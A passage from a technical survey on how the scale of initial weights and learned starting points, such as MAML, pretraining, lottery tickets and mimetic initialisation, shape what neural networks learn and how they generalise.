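The second term corrects the initial function at the training inputs and spreads the correction to other inputs according to the kernel. If the kernel between x and every training input is zero, the prediction at x is still f₀(x).

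An ordinary linear model shows the same effect. In the earlier example with inputs (1, 2) and label 5, gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm coefficients (1, 2). From the random start (2, −1), it reaches (3, 1). Both solutions fit the example, but the second keeps all of its starting point because (2, −1) is perpendicular to the training input. For the new input (1, 0), the two solutions predict 1 and 3.

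The leftover grows with scale, since f₀ is proportional to α^D. As Woodworth and colleagues explain, Chizat and his co-authors suggest removing it by choosing initial weights that make f₀ zero. One way is to duplicate every unit and flip the sign of the copy's outgoing weight, so that the two cancel at the start but can become different during training. In the simple linear model, starting uᵢ and vᵢ at the same value makes f₀ zero. Averaging the predictions of many networks with different random starts also shrinks the leftover, since their random initial functions average out to zero.

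### Keeping wide networks in the rich regime

Width makes a network lazy because the more units it has, the less each unit's activity has to change to produce a given change in the output. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units, whose output is the sum of their activities multiplied by outgoing weights aⱼ. Under the usual rules, these weights have a typical size of 1/√n. Gradient descent on the incoming weights changes each unit's activity in proportion to its outgoing weight, say by c × aⱼ, which changes the output by c times the sum of all the aⱼ². That sum is about 1, so to change the output by 1, c must be about 1, and each activity changes by only about 1/√n. With 10,000 units, this is 0.01, while the activities themselves are of order 1.

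Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal update parametrisation, or μP, starts the outgoing weights at a typical size of 1/n instead. The sum of their squares is then about 1/n, so changing the output by 1 requires c = n. Each activity therefore changes by about n × 1/n = 1, and the network still learns features however wide it gets. The initial output is a sum of n random terms of size 1/n, which totals about 1/√n, so the random initial function shrinks as the network widens.

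The name refers to the learning rates, which μP sets separately for each layer so that every layer's activities change as much as possible without growing out of control. In this example, plain gradient descent needs a learning rate for the incoming weights that grows in proportion to n. Adam, a widely used optimiser, needs a different rule because it divides each weight's slope by a running estimate of the slope's typical size. Every weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, and the activity of a unit that adds up n inputs can change by n times that rate. For the weights between two hidden layers, μP therefore makes Adam's learning rate proportional to 1/n, so a network four times as wide gets a quarter of the rate. The initial variance of these weights stays proportional to 1/n, as in the schemes of Glorot and He.

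Engineers use μP mainly because it lets them reuse a learning rate tuned on a narrow network for a much wider one of the same design. The calculation also shows that whether initial weights count as "small" or "large" depends on the network's width. Woodworth and colleagues prove that some factorised models become lazy as they widen even if their initial scale shrinks to zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough.

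### Grokking

Large initial weights can also delay generalisation, as in grokking. Adding weight decay to the model with u and v shows how. Training on the loss alone multiplies uᵢ and divides vᵢ by the same factor, so their product stays at its starting value of α². Weight decay shrinks both, so the product falls. As long as the model still fits the example, its coefficients are those it would have reached from a smaller α, and training slowly moves it down the rows of the table above.

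Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0), and weight decay shrinks every parameter by 0.001% per step, which is weak enough to leave the fit almost exact. Starting at α = 10, the model fits its example almost at once with (0.80, 0.40), then needs about 460,000 more steps to reach (0.95, 0.10). Starting at α = 1, it needs about 230,000, and starting at α = 0.1, it gets there as soon as it fits the example. Training error stays close to zero during these extra steps. Without weight decay, the model would never reach (0.95, 0.10) from α = 10 or α = 1.

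Researchers first saw grokking in networks learning modular arithmetic. Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark then produced it on ordinary data, including handwritten digits, by enlarging the initial weights. In Ali's summary of their account (*Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, 2026), weight decay gradually brings the size of the weights into a range where the network generalises. Ali's own experiments on modular arithmetic fit this account. Networks generalised five times as fast with well-tuned weight decay throughout training as with weight decay applied only for a limited period.

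### Composing rules or memorising them

In transformers, the initial scale can determine how a network answers kinds of questions that were not in its training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, gave small transformers sequences that contained a number followed by two symbols, along with other numbers that did not affect the answer. Each of four symbols stood for an operation: add 5, add 1, subtract 2 or subtract 8. The correct answer was the result of applying the two operations to the number in order.

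Four symbols make 16 ordered pairs, and the training data taught 14 of them correctly. For "subtract 2, then subtract 8", it gave a deliberately wrong answer, the number minus 6. It omitted the reverse pair, "subtract 8, then subtract 2". Given the number 50 and this unseen pair, a network that applies the two operations outputs 40, while a network that copies the answer taught for the opposite order outputs 44.

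Transformers with small initial weights answered 40, and those with larger ones answered 44. With very large weights, deep transformers did badly even on pairs from the training data. Zhang and colleagues drew the weights with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer, so a larger γ means smaller weights. For a layer with 100 inputs, γ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give standard deviations of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.025.

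In the networks with small initial weights, the first layer combined the number with each symbol separately, and the second put the results together. This method needs only 4 rules, one for each symbol. In the networks with larger initial weights, the first layer merged the two symbols and lost their order, a method that needs 10 rules, one for each unordered pair. When the initial weights were small, the weights of many units also ended up pointing in the same few directions, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of low complexity.

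Zhang and colleagues call the first solution reasoning and the second memorisation, but the second also follows a rule. Order made no difference for any of the correctly taught pairs, so a learner could sensibly infer that it never does. The data don't settle which answer is right, and the initial scale pushes the network towards one of them. For each type of answer, Zhang and colleagues' maps of the results show the best accuracy out of nine learning rates. The maps therefore show what a given scale allows at some learning rate, and may exaggerate how reliably it produces that answer.

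*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, a follow-up by the same group (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), removed this ambiguity by dropping the wrong answers and withholding the pair in both orders. With fixed weight decay, GPT-2 models with large initial weights memorised individual examples. Models with intermediate initial weights handled new numbers with familiar pairs but failed on the unseen pairs, and those with small initial weights handled both. In *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) trained transformers on a mixture of mappings to memorise and mappings that followed a rule. Smaller initial weights biased the models more strongly towards learning the rule.

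The 2025 follow-up also tested more realistic tasks. An image generator that had seen only some combinations of size, colour and shape drew a triangle when asked for a small red circle. With smaller initial weights, it drew the circle. Transformers were also trained on addition without any pairs in which both numbers were between 400 and 600, then tested on those pairs. Those with small initial weights generally learned a correct rule, unlike those with large ones. GPT-2 Medium models trained on 40 billion tokens of code, or of code and Wikipedia, also predicted text better when their initial weights were smaller.

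Zhang and colleagues compared models trained with small initial weights and strong weight decay to models trained with large initial weights and weak decay. They used SCAN and COGS, two tests of whether a model can combine familiar words and commands in new ways. The models with small initial weights and strong decay did better at every amount of data, but because both settings changed together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the initial weights.

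Ali found that smaller initial weights are not always better. In Ali's version of the task, each of 8 symbols stood for a random rearrangement of 16 items, and a two-layer transformer had to apply unseen pairs of them. Ali set the standard deviation of the initial weights to γ/√d, so a larger γ means larger weights, the opposite of Zhang's convention. At γ = 1.1, all 12 random starts reached at least 84% accuracy on unseen pairs, but at γ = 0.5 only 8 of 12 exceeded 50%. For a layer with 64 inputs, Ali's best range of 0.8 to 1.1 corresponds to about 0.55 to 0.48 in Zhang's notation. Zhang's GPT-2 models failed on unseen pairs at close to that scale, so the boundary between success and failure must also depend on the task, the model and the rest of the training.

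Ali attributes the failures at small scales to slow learning. In a simplified model, the part of the network that memorises learns at a rate that does not depend on γ, while the part that composes rules learns at a rate proportional to γ². Halving the initial weights therefore makes the rule-composing part learn four times more slowly, and training may end before it catches up.

Without weight decay, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed between 13% and 17% at every scale. The timing of weight decay also mattered. With γ = 0.8, applying it only during the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps gave 15%, no better than omitting it. Applying it only during steps 5,000 to 10,000 gave 93%, about as good as the 91% from applying it throughout. The paper gives inconsistent figures for applying it only during the last 5,000 steps, with 73.5% in its results and 15% in its introduction.

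Moving the start of the 5,000-step period from step 0 to step 400 raised accuracy from 15% to 93%. Ali concludes that weight decay in the first few hundred steps is useless. But the period also ended 400 steps later, so the extra steps after step 5,000 could equally be responsible. The models were very small, and none of the schedules worked on a split of SCAN.

### How long the effect lasts

Das and colleagues measured how much the initial weight scale still affects test accuracy after training. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, drawing the initial weights with variance σ_w²/fan-in. They trained one network for each combination of 25 values of σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, which made 6,250 networks. Each trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) with an initial learning rate of 0.001. For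 each optimiser and batch size, they defined initialisation memory as the gap between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across the values of σ_w.

With a batch size of 128, plain SGD got steadily worse as the scale rose, although average training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale. Adam's accuracy hardly changed.

| σ_w | SGD, test accuracy | Adam, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
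| 0.1 | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| 0.5 | 72.7% | 87.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 87.6% |
| 1.8 | 62.0% | 86.1% |
| 2.5 | 58.6% | 84.5% |

Over all 25 scales, the gap was 26.5 percentage points for SGD and 4.3 for Adam. A low learning rate is a severe test for SGD, so Das and colleagues also tried other settings. The next table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Training | Batch size 16 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|
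| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 epochs | 21.9 | about 26 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, penalty on large weights (0.01) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Training for 5,000 epochs hardly helped, although this check used only one seed and five scales. Das and colleagues tried a standard tuned recipe for SGD, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images. With a batch size of 128, it gave 94.2% accuracy at both scales they tried, 0.1 and 2.5.

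A smaller gap did not always come with better predictions. With a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty, the gap was small partly because accuracy was only 78% to 82% at every scale, compared with 88% at the best scales when the learning rate was 0.01. The networks trained at 0.1 did not fit even their training images. In deeper ResNets, with 56 and 110 layers, larger initial weights increasingly prevented the network from fitting the training data at all.

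### Time scales of forgetting

Das and colleagues propose that three running totals, rather than the number of epochs, determine how fast training forgets its initial scale. With learning rate η, batch size b and penalty strength λ, these are

- Ση²/b for the noise of plain SGD;
- λΣη for an explicit penalty on large weights;
- Ση for adaptive optimisers such as Adam,

where each sum runs over all training steps. The reasoning comes from a network with two weights that predicts abx. Gradient descent with very small steps leaves a² − b² exactly unchanged. If the weights start at a = 1 and b = 6 and the product has to be 1, training ends near a = 0.17 and b = 5.92, so the final weights still show how unequal they were at the start. The solution with the smallest weights, a = b = 1, is far away.

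A penalty on large weights multiplies a² − b² by e^(−2λt) over a training time t. The finite steps of ordinary gradient descent also change a² − b², but only by an amount proportional to η² per step, where η is the learning rate. The part of this change that comes from random batches is proportional to η² divided by the batch size. Adam rescales the gradients for a and b differently, so it can change a² − b² by an amount proportional to η per step, which is much larger than η² when η is small.

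Extra epochs were useless because Ση²/b stayed small. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, 300 epochs make 93,750 steps, and the total is about 0.0007 if we ignore the gradual reduction of the learning rate. After 5,000 epochs it is still only 0.012. With a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches 4.7 in 300 epochs, and the gap falls to 9.7 points.

If the second total is the right measure of training time, runs with similar values of λΣη should have similar gaps, whatever their batch size and learning rate. The runs with an explicit penalty allow a rough check, though most of them used one seed.

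| Batch size | Learning rate | Penalty λ | λΣη | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 18.5 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 17.4 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 7.5 | 0.4 |

The total predicts roughly when the gap closes, but the last two rows have the same total and their closing points differ by a factor of seven. Das and colleagues present the formulas as a way of organising their results. They proved the underlying calculations only for linear networks, where the formulas give the size of a change but not always its direction.

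### Initial scale or step size?

These results may have another explanation, because all the networks in the main experiment used batch normalisation. It rescales each unit's signals to a standard size, so multiplying the weights of a layer that precedes it by 25 leaves the network's function almost unchanged. But the slopes with respect to those weights become 25 times smaller while the weights are 25 times larger, so each step of SGD changes the weights 625 times less relative to their size. Raising σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5 therefore greatly slows training in most of the network's layers, while barely changing what they compute at the start.

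The normalisation's own parameters do not slow down in this way. At large scales, these parameters and the last layer could fit the training images while the features in the other layers were still close to random, as in the lazy regime. Once the images fit, the slopes are nearly zero, which would explain why thousands of extra epochs made no difference. Adam's steps do not shrink with the slopes, so the same change of scale slows the weights' relative movement by a factor of only 25. A penalty on large weights shrinks them until the steps become effective again. This reading is compatible with the proposed time scales, but it would mean that the experiment mainly measures how fast different layers learn.

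Das and colleagues conclude more broadly that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, rather than from the random network at the start. Their results do not establish this, because every network in the main comparison had the same architecture, and a shared preference cannot show up as a difference between scales. The scale of the initial weights also hardly affects the prior of a network with batch normalisation, so a training procedure can remove all dependence on scale and leave the architecture's own preferences intact.

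The measure also averages over seeds, so it misses anything that differs from one random draw to the next. For example, two networks can both score 94% but misclassify different images. Das and colleagues cite work by Yao Tong and others, which found that a language model can retain a recognisable fingerprint of the random seed it started from. Das and colleagues did not test different scales for different layers, μP, or networks larger than those used for CIFAR-10. They accept that the initial weights can have a lasting effect on the result when training uses small steps, large batches and no weight decay.

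## Pretrained and meta-learned starting weights

Two networks can have the same architecture and number of parameters and differ only in their starting weights. If one learns a task from far fewer examples, its starting weights must have supplied something that the other had to get from data. The previous section covered varying the size of random weights. Researchers can also choose the individual weights, usually by learning them from other tasks.

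### Learning where to start

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, searches for starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly. It repeats four steps:

1. Sample a task from a family of related tasks, with a training set and a test set.
2. Copy the current starting weights and train the copy briefly on the training set.
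3. Measure the copy's loss on the test set.
4. Adjust the original starting weights in the direction that would have lowered this loss.

Ordinary pretraining minimises the loss on the pooled data, whereas MAML minimises the loss after a little more training, which can lead to quite different weights. For example, the model ŷ = wx might be trained on two equally common tasks. In task A every input is 3 and the correct slope is 4, while in task B every input is 1 and the correct slope is 6. A gradient step of size 0.05 removes 90% of the error in w on task A but only 10% on task B, because larger inputs make the loss steeper.

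| Starting weight | Loss on both tasks before training | Loss after one step on each task |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (pretraining) | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 5.8 (MAML) | 29.2 | 0.3 |

MAML starts close to the answer for task B because a single step is enough to correct the error on task A.

### The starting point as the centre of a prior

*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) showed that brief training from a chosen start can amount to Bayesian inference. In linear regression with squared error, k steps of gradient descent from θ give exactly the most probable weights given the data and a Gaussian prior centred on θ.

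The one-weight case shows why. Suppose each step multiplies the distance to the best-fitting weight w* by a factor r between 0 and 1. After k steps the weight is r^k θ + (1 − r^k) w*. A Bayesian with a prior of mean θ and variance q also ends up with a weighted average of θ and w*. If the noise has variance 1 and h is the sum of the squared inputs, the weight on θ is 1/(1 + hq). The two answers agree when

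q = (r^(−k) − 1)/h

With h = 1, r = ½, a start of 5 and a best fit of 9, this gives the following.

| Steps | Variance of the equivalent prior | Weight after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8.996 |

The starting weights set the centre of the prior. MAML estimates this centre from the sampled tasks, a practice statisticians call empirical Bayes. The width depends on the number of gradient steps and on the inputs of the task at hand, so this is not strictly a prior, which would be fixed before any data arrive.

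Long training corresponds to a very wide prior, so the starting weights eventually stop mattering in every direction that the data determine. They still matter in the other directions, however long training lasts. In the earlier linear example, training from (2, −1) never removed the component of the starting weights perpendicular to the training input. The result is weaker for deep networks, where Grant and colleagues argue that early stopping still acts as an implicit prior but have no exact formula for it.

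### A prior over languages

*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) used MAML to give a network a chosen prior over formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior is defined by a probabilistic model that builds such rules from a few primitives, such as joining strings, choosing between them, repeating them (recursion) and making two parts of a string match (synchrony). Rules with fewer primitives are more probable.

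They then ran 25,000 rounds of meta-learning on languages sampled from this model. The network was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and predicts the next. They tested it on 56 formal languages that Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi had used for a Bayesian learner that searches through programs.

The meta-trained network needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner. The same LSTM, trained the same way from random starting weights, needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days per language, while the network took at most five minutes. In an earlier version of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that ordinary pretraining on the same languages worked substantially worse than MAML.

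To check that the starting weights encoded the intended assumptions, McCoy and Griffiths removed one primitive at a time from the meta-training languages. When they removed recursion, the network needed more examples to learn languages that require it. When they removed synchrony, the network did worse on languages that require both recursion and synchrony.

The effect on English was much smaller. After training on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children, the meta-trained network had a perplexity of 19.66 and the standard one 19.75. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. With so much text, a prior could help only a little. In the 2023 version, the largest gain came from a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, where meta-training lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language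 models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the paper, denies that the simulations show rapid learning of English.

### A preference for simplicity, or a counter?

The network may have succeeded without acquiring a preference for simple rules. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) proposes that meta-training instead builds useful mechanisms into the weights, such as a counter that tracks how many As have occurred.

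They meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 languages, sampling mostly simple ones in some runs and mostly complex ones in others. Both kinds of run helped about equally, although a learned preference for complex rules should have hurt. Meta-training on a single language could help as much as meta-training on all 5,000, provided that the language required something like counting, as aⁿbⁿ does (n copies of a followed by n copies of b). Meta-training on languages that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise gave little benefit. Meta-training also did not help GRUs, a related type of network that cannot count in the way LSTMs can.

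This account also fits the experiment with missing primitives, since training without recursion gives a network no pressure to develop a mechanism for it. However, Goodale and colleagues did not examine the internals of their networks for counters. In their single-language runs, they also trained on short strings and tested on longer ones at every round, which directly rewarded rules that extend to new lengths.

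In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well and colleagues (2026) object to the word "prior". A Bayesian prior is a distribution over hypotheses that affects the final answer however long the learner computes, whereas starting weights are a single hypothesis, and no term in the training loss refers to them. McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each small dataset for only 6 to 15 epochs. When Well and colleagues trained for about 55 epochs on 10 or 100 strings, they found overfitting on all 56 languages. The overfitting was clearest where few test strings had also appeared in training.

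They also question the original score, which uses only the 25 most probable strings. For aⁿbⁿ, they check whether the network ends each string at the right place.

| Training strings | Largest n in training | Original score (maximum 1) | Largest n with the right ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

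A learner that had found the rule would succeed at every n, as Yang and Piantadosi's did. In the first row, though, the network could count to 51 after only ten strings with n no greater than 4, and ten thousand times as much data did not improve on that. The starting weights seem to have already contained an imprecise counter, which favours Goodale's account, although Well and colleagues give no figures for random starting weights.

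Their objection is a reason not to call the starting weights alone a prior, since the inductive bias comes from the starting weights and the stopping rule together. It does not undermine the tenfold reduction in examples, because the standard network had the same training procedure and early stopping.

### Can a good start replace a good architecture?

In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) meta-trained 430 networks of four types and compared them with randomly initialised networks of the same designs. In one task, a network saw five examples of each of 20 handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets and then had to tell the characters apart.

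| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned start, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% |

With meta-learned starting weights, the transformer and even the fully connected network outperformed a convolutional network with random starting weights. On an easier task with simple logical concepts, the differences between architectures almost disappeared. The starting weights alone do not explain these results, because the method also learned a separate step size for every weight.

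Architecture mattered more when the new tasks differed from those in meta-training. When Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained only on ancient alphabets, the convolutional network still reached 89.8%, but the transformer fell to 55.4%.

A learned start can also be worse than a random one. In another task, networks had to infer a remainder function, such as the remainder after division by 7, from noisy examples. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on divisors up to 20 and tested on divisors from 21 to 40. Given an example for every whole number from 0 to 99, an LSTM's mean squared error after one step was 113 from the meta-learned start and 38 from a random start. Plots show a meta-trained LSTM fitting curves like those of the smaller divisors even though the examples clearly followed a different pattern, which is the effect a confident prior centred in the wrong place would have.

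### Fine-tuning and intrinsic dimension

Pretraining followed by fine-tuning applies the same idea at a much larger scale. Engineers train a language model to predict words in a huge collection of text, then start training on a narrower task from the resulting weights. Unlike MAML, pretraining does not involve testing how quickly the model learns something new, but it can make later tasks much easier.

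Intrinsic dimension measures how much easier a task is to learn from pretrained weights. As in the compression method of Lotfi and colleagues, training adjusts only d numbers, and a fixed random matrix turns them into changes to all the starting weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d for which training still succeeds. Chunyuan Li and others, who proposed the measure in 2018, counted training as successful if it reached 90% of the full network's performance, so if full training reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. Effective dimensionality, by contrast, counts the directions of high curvature around a network that has already finished training.

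Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured intrinsic dimensionality for BERT and RoBERTa, two families of pretrained language models. The MRPC task is to classify whether two sentences mean the same thing, and it has about 3,700 training examples. QQP is the same task for pairs of questions, with about 363,000 training examples. The table gives results for a version of the method that also learns one scaling factor per layer.

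| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million parameters, yet adjusting 207 numbers was enough to reach the target on MRPC. The larger model in each family needed fewer numbers than the smaller one, and this trend held across more than a dozen models with different pretraining methods.

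The most direct evidence comes from Aghajanyan and colleagues, who pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension kept falling, although the parameter count never changed and the pretraining data did not include the tasks. Later checkpoints also reached higher accuracy after fine-tuning, which raised the target accuracy used to measure intrinsic dimension, yet they met it with fewer adjustable parameters. The number of parameters a task needs therefore depends on the starting weights.

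Describing what fine-tuning changed with 207 numbers at 32 bits each takes only 828 bytes. The countable-hypothesis bound at 95% confidence would then add 0.79 to the training error on MRPC but only 0.15 on QQP, which has far more examples. The bound is valid only if pretraining did not use the task's training examples.

The 90% target is lenient, since a model with 76.5% accuracy instead of 85% makes over 50% more errors. The models in the study date from 2018 to 2020, and the trend with size may not continue in today's much larger models. LoRA, now a common fine-tuning method, relies on a similar restriction. It adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices, so a rank-8 change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Engineers choose the rank in advance, so LoRA's success does not show the smallest number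 of trained parameters that would work.

### Lottery tickets

Individual random weights can matter too. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their original random values and trained it again. This sparse network could match the full one's accuracy in a similar number of steps, but it trained worse when given new random weights. They called such a combination of connections and starting weights a winning ticket, and conjectured that ordinary random networks contain them.

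For larger networks, researchers had to reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training, so the useful starting weights come partly from the data. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) states that researchers do find such subnetworks after training the full network for a short time, but that nobody knows whether they exist in general at random initialisation. *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (2019) points out that the results are not strictly winning tickets, since they no longer start from the original random weights.

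A stronger claim is that a large random network contains subnetworks that perform well without training the weights. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for sufficiently large networks. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) describes later proofs that need far fewer extra parameters.

These proofs reveal little about the assumptions built into random starting weights, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a way of learning from data. The Boolean network with 2,001 parameters has 2^2,001 possible subnetworks but can compute at most 2^128 functions, so it would not be surprising to find a subnetwork that computes almost any given function. The wiring of the original winning tickets also comes from a fully trained network, so it does not reflect only assumptions made before seeing data.

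### Starting weights that imitate trained ones

Part of what pretraining supplies can be written as a simple rule. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, looked for patterns in the weights of pretrained transformers, particularly those for images. An attention layer uses "query" and "key" matrices to decide which parts of the input each position draws on, and "value" and "projection" matrices to decide what it takes from them. In the trained models, the product of the query and key weights resembled the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product of the value and projection weights resembled the negative of the identity.

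Trockman and Kolter drew new starting weights with these two properties and trained the networks as usual. Accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and more than 4 on ImageNet. A query–key product close to the identity makes each position attend most to positions with similar content, including itself, which seems to be a good assumption for images. Unlike the rules of Glorot and He, this method specifies how weights depend on each other as well as how large they are. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (Trockman and Kolter, 2026) describes such dependence as the defining feature of mimetic initialisation and lists versions of it for convolutional and other layers.

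Such a rule can replace more of pretraining on some tasks than on others. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) reports that Mamba models, an alternative to transformers, learned to copy strings of 50 characters about as well from mimetic weights as from pretrained ones. Copying needs one specific mechanism, and some layers of the pretrained model had weights similar to the mimetic ones. In *Initializing Models with Larger Ones* (2023), small image models that started from a selection of a larger model's trained weights did much better than those that started from mimetic weights.

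*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained a model with 400 million parameters on synthetic data from simulated grids of interacting cells before training it on ordinary text. Training on the synthetic data first improved the model's predictions of text. Mimetic initialisation gave at most a marginal improvement, even with the best of several settings, so most of the benefit of the synthetic data must lie in structure that two approximate matrix products do not capture.
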